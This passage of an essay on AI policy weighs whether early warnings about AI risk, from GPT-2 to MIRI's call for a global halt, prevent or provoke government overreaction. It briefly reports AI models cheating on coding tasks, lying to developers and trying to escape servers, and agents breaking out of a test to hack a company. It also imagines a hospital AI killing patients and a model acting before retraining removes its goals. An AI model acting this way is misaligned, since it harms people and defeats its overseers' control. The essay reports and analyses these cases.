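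OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the complete model in November. Meanwhile, its research partners tested the dangers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72 per cent of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda.

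The danger was real in tests, but outside them OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that the company could not know of every threat. Withholding the model can't explain much of this, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had recreated an open-source version and thought secrecy had done more to slow research on detecting fake text than to slow copying. OpenAI did have some influence on other developers. The Allen Institute for AI released its own model in stages, and an independent researcher who had planned to publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI changed his mind after talking to the company.

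Five years later, Clark reviewed the predictions in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (2024). Every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and with less effect than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use of language models, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark thought he and his colleagues had gone wrong by imagining what an evil OpenAI would do, when very few organisations had comparable skill. Misuse spread only after products such as ChatGPT had made the technology easy to use. He also regretted that they had tested how convincing fake news was but had not done the same for impersonation.

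Clark compared this to the traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. He wrote that people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will do but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

An official can have good reason to stop listening to an expert who is right about the danger. In a hypothetical case, an official starts with even odds that an adviser is reliable. Reliable advisers get the date of a new danger wrong four times in ten, and unreliable ones eight times in ten. After one missed date, the official should put the chance that the adviser is reliable at one in three, and after two, at one in five. The adviser has then lost much of the influence needed to address the danger, which may be as large as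 ever.

Miles Brundage, who also signed the GPT-2 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from it. In March 2025, OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as outsized. Brundage, who had left the company by then, replied that OpenAI had released the model step by step, shared what it learned at each step, and received thanks from many security experts (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was now treating safety concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", an attitude he thought was very dangerous for advanced systems.

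Brundage has a good case about the release itself, because it delayed a modest model by nine months and OpenAI could reverse it at any time. Clark's point about timing still holds, because a company can undo a cautious release more easily than an expert can recover a reputation. But experts sometimes get the timing right. Anthropic's 2023 forecast about cyber risks came true on schedule, yet it persuaded few policymakers in advance. Nobody has measured whether earlier alarms, such as the one over GPT-2, were part of the reason.

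### Rules that miss the risk and powers that stay

If a legislature had acted on OpenAI's warning in 2019, it might have required a licence for any model as capable as GPT-2. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train then, and he puts the cost at $250 in 2024, a roughly two hundredfold fall. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gives a lower figure of around $20. Such a law would soon have covered students' weekend projects. It would also have targeted impersonation and propaganda but missed the large volume of cheap text written for advertising money.

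Amodei accepts this argument for 2023 and 2024. He connects it to the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated economic trade-offs, which makes their rules burdensome and ineffective. His agreement carries some weight because by 2026 he was asking for binding law himself. He and the critics disagree about whether officials now know enough to write such a law.

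Dean Ball, who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks people are still far from understanding the shape of the long-term problem. He does take the risks seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that there was at least an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans at all cognitive work, within twenty years. He also worried about misuse, and mocked the idea that society could rely on suing the terrorist after a pandemic. But he argued that "regulation invites path dependency", because early choices narrow later ones. His example was open-source AI, which anybody can download and modify. It might turn out to be a useful check on the power of the big AI companies, and a law restricting it now could remove that check before anyone knew they needed it.

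In 2024 Clark warned of a regulatory ratchet. He wrote that the more a proposal stresses risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator, and that governments rarely return power, so whatever they receive today is "the floor of their power in the future". He therefore increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, to make large open-source models harder to release, to halt AI development worldwide, or to create new agencies that companies must satisfy before releasing a model. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to him to have discouraged reactor construction. He saw some value in these proposals, but he wanted their supporters to treat the new powers as dangerous in themselves.

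It is less clear that the ratchet is a reason to wait. In the inequality *p* × *S* > *W*, a rule that nobody repeals makes *W*, the harm from acting on the warning, much larger. But legislators are no more likely to repeal a bad rule passed in a panic, so the ratchet also increases *S*, the harm that preparation would prevent. If both kinds of rule last equally long and the harm grows in proportion, the ratchet favours neither acting early nor waiting. It favours waiting only if early powers make the later response worse. They could, because a government that already licenses AI models when a disaster strikes can tighten the licence overnight, while one without licensing has to pass a law first.

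Clark's solution was to ask for less. He wrote that in policy "a little goes a long way", and that it was better to advocate a few ideas that would be good in any future than to rely on one forecast. He still believed in one request from the 2019 announcement, that governments monitor what AI can do and how it affects society. By 2024 he had promoted it in testimony to Congress, at the summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and by lobbying for more money for NIST, the US standards agency. He thought much of the disagreement over AI policy came from different assumptions about how quickly particular abilities would improve, which governments could check for themselves.

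Clark therefore agrees with the critics about licensing and with the supporters of early engagement about state capacity. These positions are consistent, but by his own reasoning a monitoring office also sets a minimum that later regulation can build on. A government with the staff to test models will find it easier to start blocking them, a power Anthropic now wants the US government to have. People who trust the evidence behind that proposal will see a government learning before it acts, as Clark wanted, while those who don't will see regulation expanding in a way that is hard to reverse.

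Clark wrote that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected. But he doubted that he and his colleagues had worked out how much liberty people would lose if they were right, or what opportunities would be lost if they were wrong.

### How early proposals provoke opposition

Clark also learned from GPT-2 that people push back when an organisation breaks with normal practice because of a future that only its members can picture. He suspected that withholding the model had encouraged others to build and publish similar ones, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. If so, the warning was an attention hazard. But nobody can test this, and researchers had other good reasons to build language models.

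He saw the same danger in politics. He wrote that people who believe AI may kill everyone can come to feel that the stakes justify almost any proposal, and fail to notice how unpopular or unreasonable their ideas sound to others. In trying to recruit support for saving the future, they "create and equip an army from the present" that fights back.

Clark published this in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February, and it was co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned about human extinction. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers who neglected these duties if serious harm followed. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment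 firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Many of them feared that the bill would make developers reluctant to release open models, since developers might be held responsible for what others did with them.

In August, Wiener removed a proposed state agency and criminal penalties from the bill. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and the legislature passed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

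The dispute fits Clark's prediction, since large companies, investors, academics and politicians united against a bill about hypothetical catastrophes. But a year later Newsom signed a milder transparency bill by the same senator, which suggests that the first bill failed more because of its content than because it came early. The first bill may even have helped the second, because after the veto Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li for advice, and their report informed the second bill.

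Opponents of AI regulation had more success in Washington. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The federal government gave up a power over AI within fifteen months of taking it, which counts against the strictest version of the ratchet. However, a president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

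Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

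According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Amodei thinks that debate focused too much on risk in 2023 and 2024, when "some of the least sensible voices" dominated it, then swung in 2025 to overstating AI's benefits. This view is close to Clark's argument, and would mean that exaggerated warnings contributed to a later under-reaction.

The evidence that early warnings caused the backlash is weak. Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, so he might well have cancelled the AI order however moderately people had talked about AI. Britain explained its refusal to sign the Paris declaration partly by saying that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security, not that it was too cautious. Investors were also pouring money into AI, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had made American politicians more worried about China. Early warnings probably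 gave opponents something to organise against, but these other pressures would have existed without the warnings.

Even a sympathetic official may find the warnings hard to use. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) describes AI policy as eschatological, or concerned with the end of the world, and thinks people with such beliefs often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". He imagines a senior policymaker who spends the morning worrying about a war in Europe, rising prices, conflict with China, and seventeen groups planning attacks. Then a nervous young person with a PhD arrives and says that something like a god is coming in two years and that everyone will die unless the government acts.

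The policymaker looks for expert advice. Some experts say AI is mostly hype, others say it matters greatly but the government should leave it alone, and others say it will probably kill everyone. Every available measure has drawbacks. Export controls on chips anger a large industry and raise tensions abroad. A new institute takes money and staff from other causes. Voluntary commitments mean negotiating with companies that have more people and better information than the government, and critics will then say the companies have captured the government. Passing a new law uses up political favours, and opponents will spend years looking for its faults.

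If the policymaker does all this and succeeds, Clark writes, the reward is having averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and few of the rest believed in. The young adviser then returns to say that these were the minimum steps and that the danger has since grown. This scenario exposes a weakness in the second step of the causal chain, where officials come to understand the risk. An official who fully accepts the warning will find every realistic measure inadequate, while one who half accepts it has little reason to adopt any. Clark did not mean the scenario to excuse politicians or to attack people who fear superintelligence.

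### The charge of self-interest

In his Paris speech, Vance also said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should wonder whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Eight months later this suspicion fell on Clark, who had written in an October 2025 essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI "czar", responded that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with the administration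 in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a statement on Anthropic's work with the government. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as saying that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics".

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and the rules then drive out start-ups and open-source developers. (The DMV, the office that issues American driving licences, is a byword for slow bureaucracy.)

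The best version of this argument holds even if everyone involved is honest. The cost of following a rule is largely fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Suppose that a testing law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while one with revenue of $40 million would pay half. The large company could still gain overall if the cost made the small one give up. Its executives might sincerely fear AI, but they would have no commercial reason to notice that the law they favoured was excessive.

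In June 2026 Nick Gillespie made a similar argument in Reason, a libertarian magazine, citing Mark Zuckerberg. When Congress wanted to regulate social media in 2018, Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, offered to help. He acknowledged that a company of Facebook's size had the resources to follow additional rules, and that a small startup might find it harder.

A law can avoid much of this problem by exempting small firms. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt them, and companies that train models above it already spend so much that tests would add comparatively little to their costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which counts against the critics' claim that safety rules benefit large incumbents. Many academics with no AI company to protect have given the same warnings as Anthropic.

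These replies work better against the claim that the warnings are a pretext than against the worry about competition. A threshold protects today's small firms, but a firm that wants to challenge Anthropic will eventually have to cross it. Open-source developers face a particular difficulty because they can't withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded. Fortune answered Sacks in a headline pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation, the industry Amodei takes as his model, but two companies make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. The high cost of developing an aircraft might have produced the same result without any regulator, so aviation doesn't settle whether safety regulation reduces competition.

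Although a company's motives don't show whether a danger exists, they are a good reason for officials to have someone with no stake in the market choose the thresholds and draft the tests, and to ask which competitors would struggle to comply.

Another critic quoted by Fortune accused Amodei of turning the public against AI and so adding to opposition to new data centres across the United States. Amodei had argued in June that this hostility was largely an outlet for wider economic fears. If the critic is right, the warnings are hurting Anthropic's own business, which makes it less likely that they are a bid for advantage.

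Anthropic has not been able to choose how the government uses its power, either. Amodei published his proposals on 11 June 2026. The next day, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The timing does not prove that his proposals prompted the order. Twelve days later, Gillespie wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI might well dislike the new federal controls, but that consumers would suffer most from them.

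## The case that under-reaction is the greater danger

Clark, Amodei and Ball disagree about when governments should regulate AI, but all of them would consider an excessive response a failure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thinks governments would fail by responding only moderately. MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history researching how to build AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. By late 2024 its staff had concluded that this research was moving much too slowly. In its end-of-year update, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

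### Telling officials that everyone could die

MIRI therefore turned from research to persuasion. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* gives the aim as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Politicians usually make laws by compromise, and MIRI fears that compromise would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it no longer worked. It expects politicians to pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. (A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.)

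Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, to ask only for what politicians already found reasonable, and to save up credibility. MIRI refused, replying that many other organisations were already taking that approach and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. It also doubted that a milder message could ever motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. It accepted that some officials might stop inviting it.

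MIRI hoped to reach officials, their advisers (especially those with national security experience) and the voters whom elected officials want to please. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, which could be a serious weakness if officials ask those experts for a second opinion. In *Import AI 377*, Clark congratulated MIRI on stating its position so clearly and admitted that he was often unsure of his own.

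A halt is an overreaction only if its costs exceed its benefits, so MIRI and the moderates disagree mostly about the size of the danger. If there is a 5 per cent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected loss is 400 million lives, and a very expensive halt would be proportionate. A commenter on the campaigner Holly Elmore's essay *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* (2025) guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. At that risk, the expected loss is 800 lives, and the same halt looks absurd. The commenter would be very surprised if a global pause passed a cost-benefit test.

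MIRI's "if and only if" is also doubtful in both directions. A government might pass a strong law for another reason, such as public anger about jobs. And a minister might fully believe the warning but still do nothing, expecting a rival country to carry on. *Warning Shots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could wait for a disaster in earlier cases because their own lives were rarely at stake, but that advanced AI threatens them personally, so they should treat it as seriously as a possible war once they realise this. The post compares AI with nuclear weapons, and notes that after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament. They never agreed on how to do it, which suggests that understanding a danger isn't enough.

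MIRI has not softened its message since. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that MIRI published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt.

### Preparing to act within weeks

MIRI also makes a request it describes as less dramatic, that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch" so they could stop AI development later if they decided to. It would consist of international controls on the computing power that AI development needs, and procedures for using them quickly. According to MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026), a warning shot could then produce broad agreement on a short pause. The United States might pause alone if confident that foreign AI was not yet a threat, and use its pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI thinks an international pause would probably be safer and easier to agree on.

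In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The agreement set thresholds for computing power, and the team later published essays explaining why it chose them and how members could stop one another from cheating in secret. Like the Solarium Commission's draft bills, the agreement is policy written in advance of a crisis, though it is far more drastic.

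Other people want similar readiness without sharing MIRI's certainty about extinction. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article, objects that companies in California must report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days but no public body has the power to act on the report. The article calls for laws that Congress could pass as soon as there was political support for them. It also calls for giving the government legal authority in advance to shut down a dangerous system at the start of a crisis, because Congress might otherwise debate for weeks while the system kept running.

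*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to sudden dangers from AI, including a loss of human control. It uses methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which experts prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. China has made such preparation official policy. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan, released in February 2025, covers AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide that September on responding to emergencies in generative AI services. Including AI in the plan does not show that Chinese officials could stop a dangerous model quickly, but it does make someone responsible for considering the problem.

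Preparation of this kind might also restrain a government. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people decide in advance how they would respond to particular incidents. They would choose before knowing which company or country would be embarrassed, so panic and self-interest would have less influence. A government that had promised a three-month pause after a certain kind of accident would find it harder to do nothing, and perhaps harder to ban everything.

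### Why a warning shot may not come

Planning around a warning shot is risky if there may never be one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any disaster that humanity survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that the world might pass the point where disaster becomes unavoidable while everyone is still content, which would make any later alarm useless.

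*Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives reasons to think that early alarms have become more likely. Companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expected to lose its goals in the next round might act before it was strong enough to succeed. AI systems are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one could overestimate its own abilities. The post argues that the chance of high-profile warning shots is worth planning for, but doesn't claim that they are likely. Months later, readers pointed out that it seemed to describe the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked into another company.

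That incident is good evidence against the view that AI would give no public sign of misbehaviour before a catastrophe. It doesn't contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who said only that it was hard to predict whether clearer warnings would come. Their stronger claim was that people would draw the wrong lesson from such warnings.

### How people could misread one

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a disaster could speed up the work they most want to stop. They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was bad people, and that the companies must hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that the next model had to be more intelligent to spot the trick.

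Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how the facts about an AI disaster might reach the public. In her example, an AI in charge of hospital equipment calculates that its intensive-care patients would cost less and suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers suggest whatever explanation suits their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest.

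*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event must meet to produce an effective response. The event has to be likely to happen, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of wanting more. Someone with influence must also have a suitable policy ready.

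An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking enough, but scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to prove that a chatbot had helped design a virus. The AI company might have deleted the relevant conversations or might prefer to hide them. Governments would also want AI's help in developing treatments. Military uses of AI also do badly on the checklist, because generals who see a rival win a battle with AI will probably want better AI themselves.

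People seem to notice a cyberattack on essential services more for the disruption to their own lives than for the technical damage. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. Even if an attack using AI caused that much disruption, many people would conclude that they needed AI to defend against AI, and if a hostile state were responsible, they would be angrier with the state than with the technology.

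Yudkowsky and Soares support their pessimism with the response to COVID-19. Some biosecurity experts had worried for years about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. The pandemic drew worldwide attention to it, yet in August 2025 the research was still largely unrestricted and the dispute had become more partisan. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, and governments had less reason to act on a suspected cause than on a proven one. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding the research.

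The results of a forecasting study mentioned in the discussion of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* look even more discouraging. People sceptical of AI risk said that a series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. Such a small change could be reasonable, since a sceptic might expect the accidents to provoke a fierce response that made AI safer. The writer who cites the figures finds this explanation unconvincing and asks whether governments had prepared for the next pandemic after COVID-19.

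### How alarms become normal

Small incidents might also accustom people to danger. Yudkowsky and Soares list AI models that cheated on programming tasks, lied to their developers, and tried to escape from servers in laboratory tests. They recall people saying in about 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI ever did such things. When it happened, people barely reacted, partly because the models tried to escape only a small fraction of the time, and only in contrived tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more competent attempt to seem like old news.

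The writer Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under Elmore's essay, objects to the concept of a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible happened that time. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, some people saw evidence that companies could not control their models, while others with the same facts saw a funny bug that Microsoft could fix. In July 2026 Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack on Hugging Face implied, though the column appeared within days of the news.

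Elmore wants to teach people, before an incident happens, how to interpret it. ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she already had firm ideas about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. She soon left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US. She thinks the benefit of any future disaster will be proportional to the persuasion done beforehand, and she finds it callous to hope for one.

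People who have learned to see every incident as proof of a general danger may stop noticing when an incident proves very little. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* mentions in a note that some critics already accuse researchers of exaggerating signs of misbehaviour in AI models. A researcher who believes the risks are very high has a motive to exaggerate, perhaps without realising it. Officials who discovered the exaggeration would trust the next report less, as Clark feared after GPT-2.

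People also disagree about whether engineers can learn from AI accidents. Another commenter on Elmore's essay thinks society should deal with AI problems as they arise, much as air-accident investigators study each crash to prevent the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this sort of argument with the example of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed the crew. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and later landed six crews on the Moon. They argue that AI developers can't learn from failures in this way because nobody can explain in detail why a model misbehaved. If they are right, a run of small accidents would give governments reasons to act, but companies wouldn't learn from it how to fix the problem.

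### Drastic powers and the wrong target

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also thinks that governments could fail catastrophically, but he fears what they might do in a panic. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects some years to pass between AI that can do most human work and AI that far exceeds human abilities. During those years, politicians would be open to many drastic measures, "some of them prudent, some of them potentially disastrous". Hurriedly nationalising AI companies might give lasting power to very few people, and censoring what advanced systems learn in training could also have long-lasting effects.

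Leicht gives reasons to expect governments to judge badly in a crisis. AI might replace many office workers at once, across regions and social classes, and their anger could lead to anything from crackdowns on the technology to welfare promises that no state could afford. Countries without access to the best systems might fall behind, and some might attack a rival before its AI made it too strong. Constant alarms would also make it hard for officials to tell which ones mattered. By the time a shock persuaded them to act, it might be too late to build the expertise to act well.

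Leicht therefore thinks it is a mistake to work out detailed policies for superintelligence now, when nobody knows what the systems or the governments will look like. He would work on employment, fair access to AI between countries, and helping governments understand the technology. This is close to the argument for state capacity, but he also wants to keep politics calm enough for capable officials to be heard. His plan needs some years to carry out, and he admits that it will not suit people who expect AI to improve explosively.

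Yudkowsky and Soares supply the best example for his side, although they meant it as encouragement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, provided that people in government were ready. But if a prepared group can use a disaster for a purpose unrelated to its cause, the group that succeeds might not be MIRI's, and might instead want to nationalise the companies, spy on AI users, or race China.

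One commenter on Elmore's essay saw no way to stop AI permanently without a permanent totalitarian state. MIRI's replies partly answer this worry, since it expects the pause after a warning shot to be short and still wants humanity to build superhuman AI once people know how to do so safely. However, a government can stop hidden AI projects only if it monitors computing power for as long as the halt lasts. Limits agreed beforehand, such as the court oversight that Chatham House proposed, would help. But even if a government has the authority to shut systems down "the moment a crisis begins", someone must still decide, with poor information, whether a crisis has begun.

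### What the three positions disagree about

An inequality helps to separate the disagreements. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It divides *S* and *W*, the benefit and harm of warning in the earlier inequality, into their parts. As a defence against overreaction, warning early pays if

*p*(*q1* − *q2*)*C* > *K* + *bB*

where:

- *p* is the chance of a crisis
- *q1* and *q2* are the chances that the government overreacts to it, without and with an early warning
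- *C* is the cost of that overreaction
- *K* is the cost of giving the warning
- *b* is the chance that the warning itself provokes a bad policy, and *B* is what that policy costs.

Suppose that *p* = 0.5, *q1* = 0.6, *q2* = 0.4, *C* = 100, *K* = 1 and *B* = 30. The warning prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. It is worth giving if *b* is 0.2, because it then causes an expected loss of only 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7, but not if *b* is 0.4, because that loss rises to 13.

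We can add under-reaction to the calculation, with a harm of 1,000. If the warning makes under-reaction to a crisis two percentage points less likely, the gain is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 10, the same as the whole gain from making overreaction twenty points less likely. If the warning makes officials stop listening, so that under-reaction becomes two points more likely, the loss is also 10.

| Effect of the warning on under-reaction | Net benefit if *b* = 0.2 | Net benefit if *b* = 0.4 |
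|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −3 |
| Two points less likely | +13 | +7 |
| Two points more likely | −7 | −13 |

People who warn governments to get a moderate response believe that *q2* is well below *q1*, and that cautious proposals, such as Anthropic's to introduce disclosure rules before binding ones, keep *b* small. Clark and other critics think *b* and *B* are larger than those giving warnings admit. For MIRI, the harm from under-reaction outweighs everything else. With these numbers, someone who shared that priority should accept a ten-point rise in overreaction if it reduced under-reaction by more than one point.

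Even if under-reaction would do far more harm than overreaction, it doesn't follow that blunt warnings are wise. Suppose under-reaction leads to extinction, and extinction counts as 1,000,000 units of harm. A warning that lowers the chance of under-reaction by 0.002 percentage points then prevents 20 units of expected harm, and one that raises it by the same amount adds 20. No study could detect so small a change in probability. MIRI therefore needs evidence that blunt warnings make officials less likely to under-react.

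People disagree partly about facts, such as how often governments overreact to a crisis. If *q1* were only 0.1, even a warning that prevented every overreaction would gain just 5, less than the lower cost of 7. People also disagree about whether warnings change what governments do. At that lower cost, a warning is worthwhile only if it makes overreaction more than 14 percentage points less likely. A third disagreement is about how often warnings provoke bad policies. With the original numbers, and leaving under-reaction aside, a warning isn't worthwhile if it provokes them more than three times in ten.

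## Do governments overreact after a disaster?

Early engagement can prevent overreaction only if governments tend to overreact. In the inequality that compared the three positions, this tendency is *q1*, the chance that an unwarned government will overreact to a crisis. Researchers have good explanations of how a crisis could lead to bad law, but they know much less about how often it does.

### How a crisis can produce bad law

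People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which is easier after a disaster. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can lead to what they call an availability cascade. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind, so more people believe in it and talk about it. Many also treat their neighbours' alarm as evidence, while doubters keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Campaigners who want a particular law can start a cascade on purpose.

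Even sensible people can end up wrong in this way. Suppose the residents of a town take turns saying whether a chemical plant is dangerous, and each has a private hunch with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If the first two say it is dangerous, the third should agree even if her own hunch is that it is safe, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her reasons the same way. If the plant is really safe, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two are both wrong and the rest of the town follows them.

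Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. To limit the harm, they would better protect civil servants from sudden public demands and set up a public database of scientific evidence on risks. Sunstein later argued for leaving more decisions to experts who don't answer to voters. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that people's fears partly express how they want society to work, so experts who overrule those fears may also be overruling people's values.

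The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the idea of a "focusing event" to explain why a disaster gets attention that years of reports did not. The public and officials learn of the harm at the same moment, and groups that already wanted change finally get a hearing. But attention need not lead to new rules. Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, contrast Birkland's work with that of the sociologist Lee Clarke, who studied "fantasy documents", technical plans that reassure everybody and let a dangerous activity continue much as before.

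Elections add pressure to do something visible. In a paper for the European Central Bank, Giannetti (2026) describes the argument that politicians add badly designed rules to the existing ones after a financial crisis because they want people to see them acting decisively. She also gives the opposing view that complicated rules may suit a complicated financial system. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2018) reports a warning from the book *Regulatory Crisis* that a very quick response may help cause the next crisis, because people settle on a simple story about what went wrong.

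### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of fraudulent accounting, and the telephone company WorldCom followed the next summer. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that Congress faced all the pressures of a crisis at once that summer. The House had passed a bill in April, but the Senate acted only after the WorldCom scandal broke, with elections due in November. Share prices were falling, and only 20 per cent of Americans had confidence in big business, compared with an average of 29 per cent over the previous five years. Companies and accountants would normally have fought over the details, but they had lost the standing to do so, and Republicans gave up their own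 bill for fear of looking obstructive.

Romano, a law professor at Yale, objects to four of the act's provisions. They required every listed company to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, banned auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, banned companies from lending money to their executives, and made executives certify the accounts. No state's company law required any of this. Both houses had drafted the rule on loans as a duty to disclose them, but the Senate changed it to a ban through an amendment that nobody debated.

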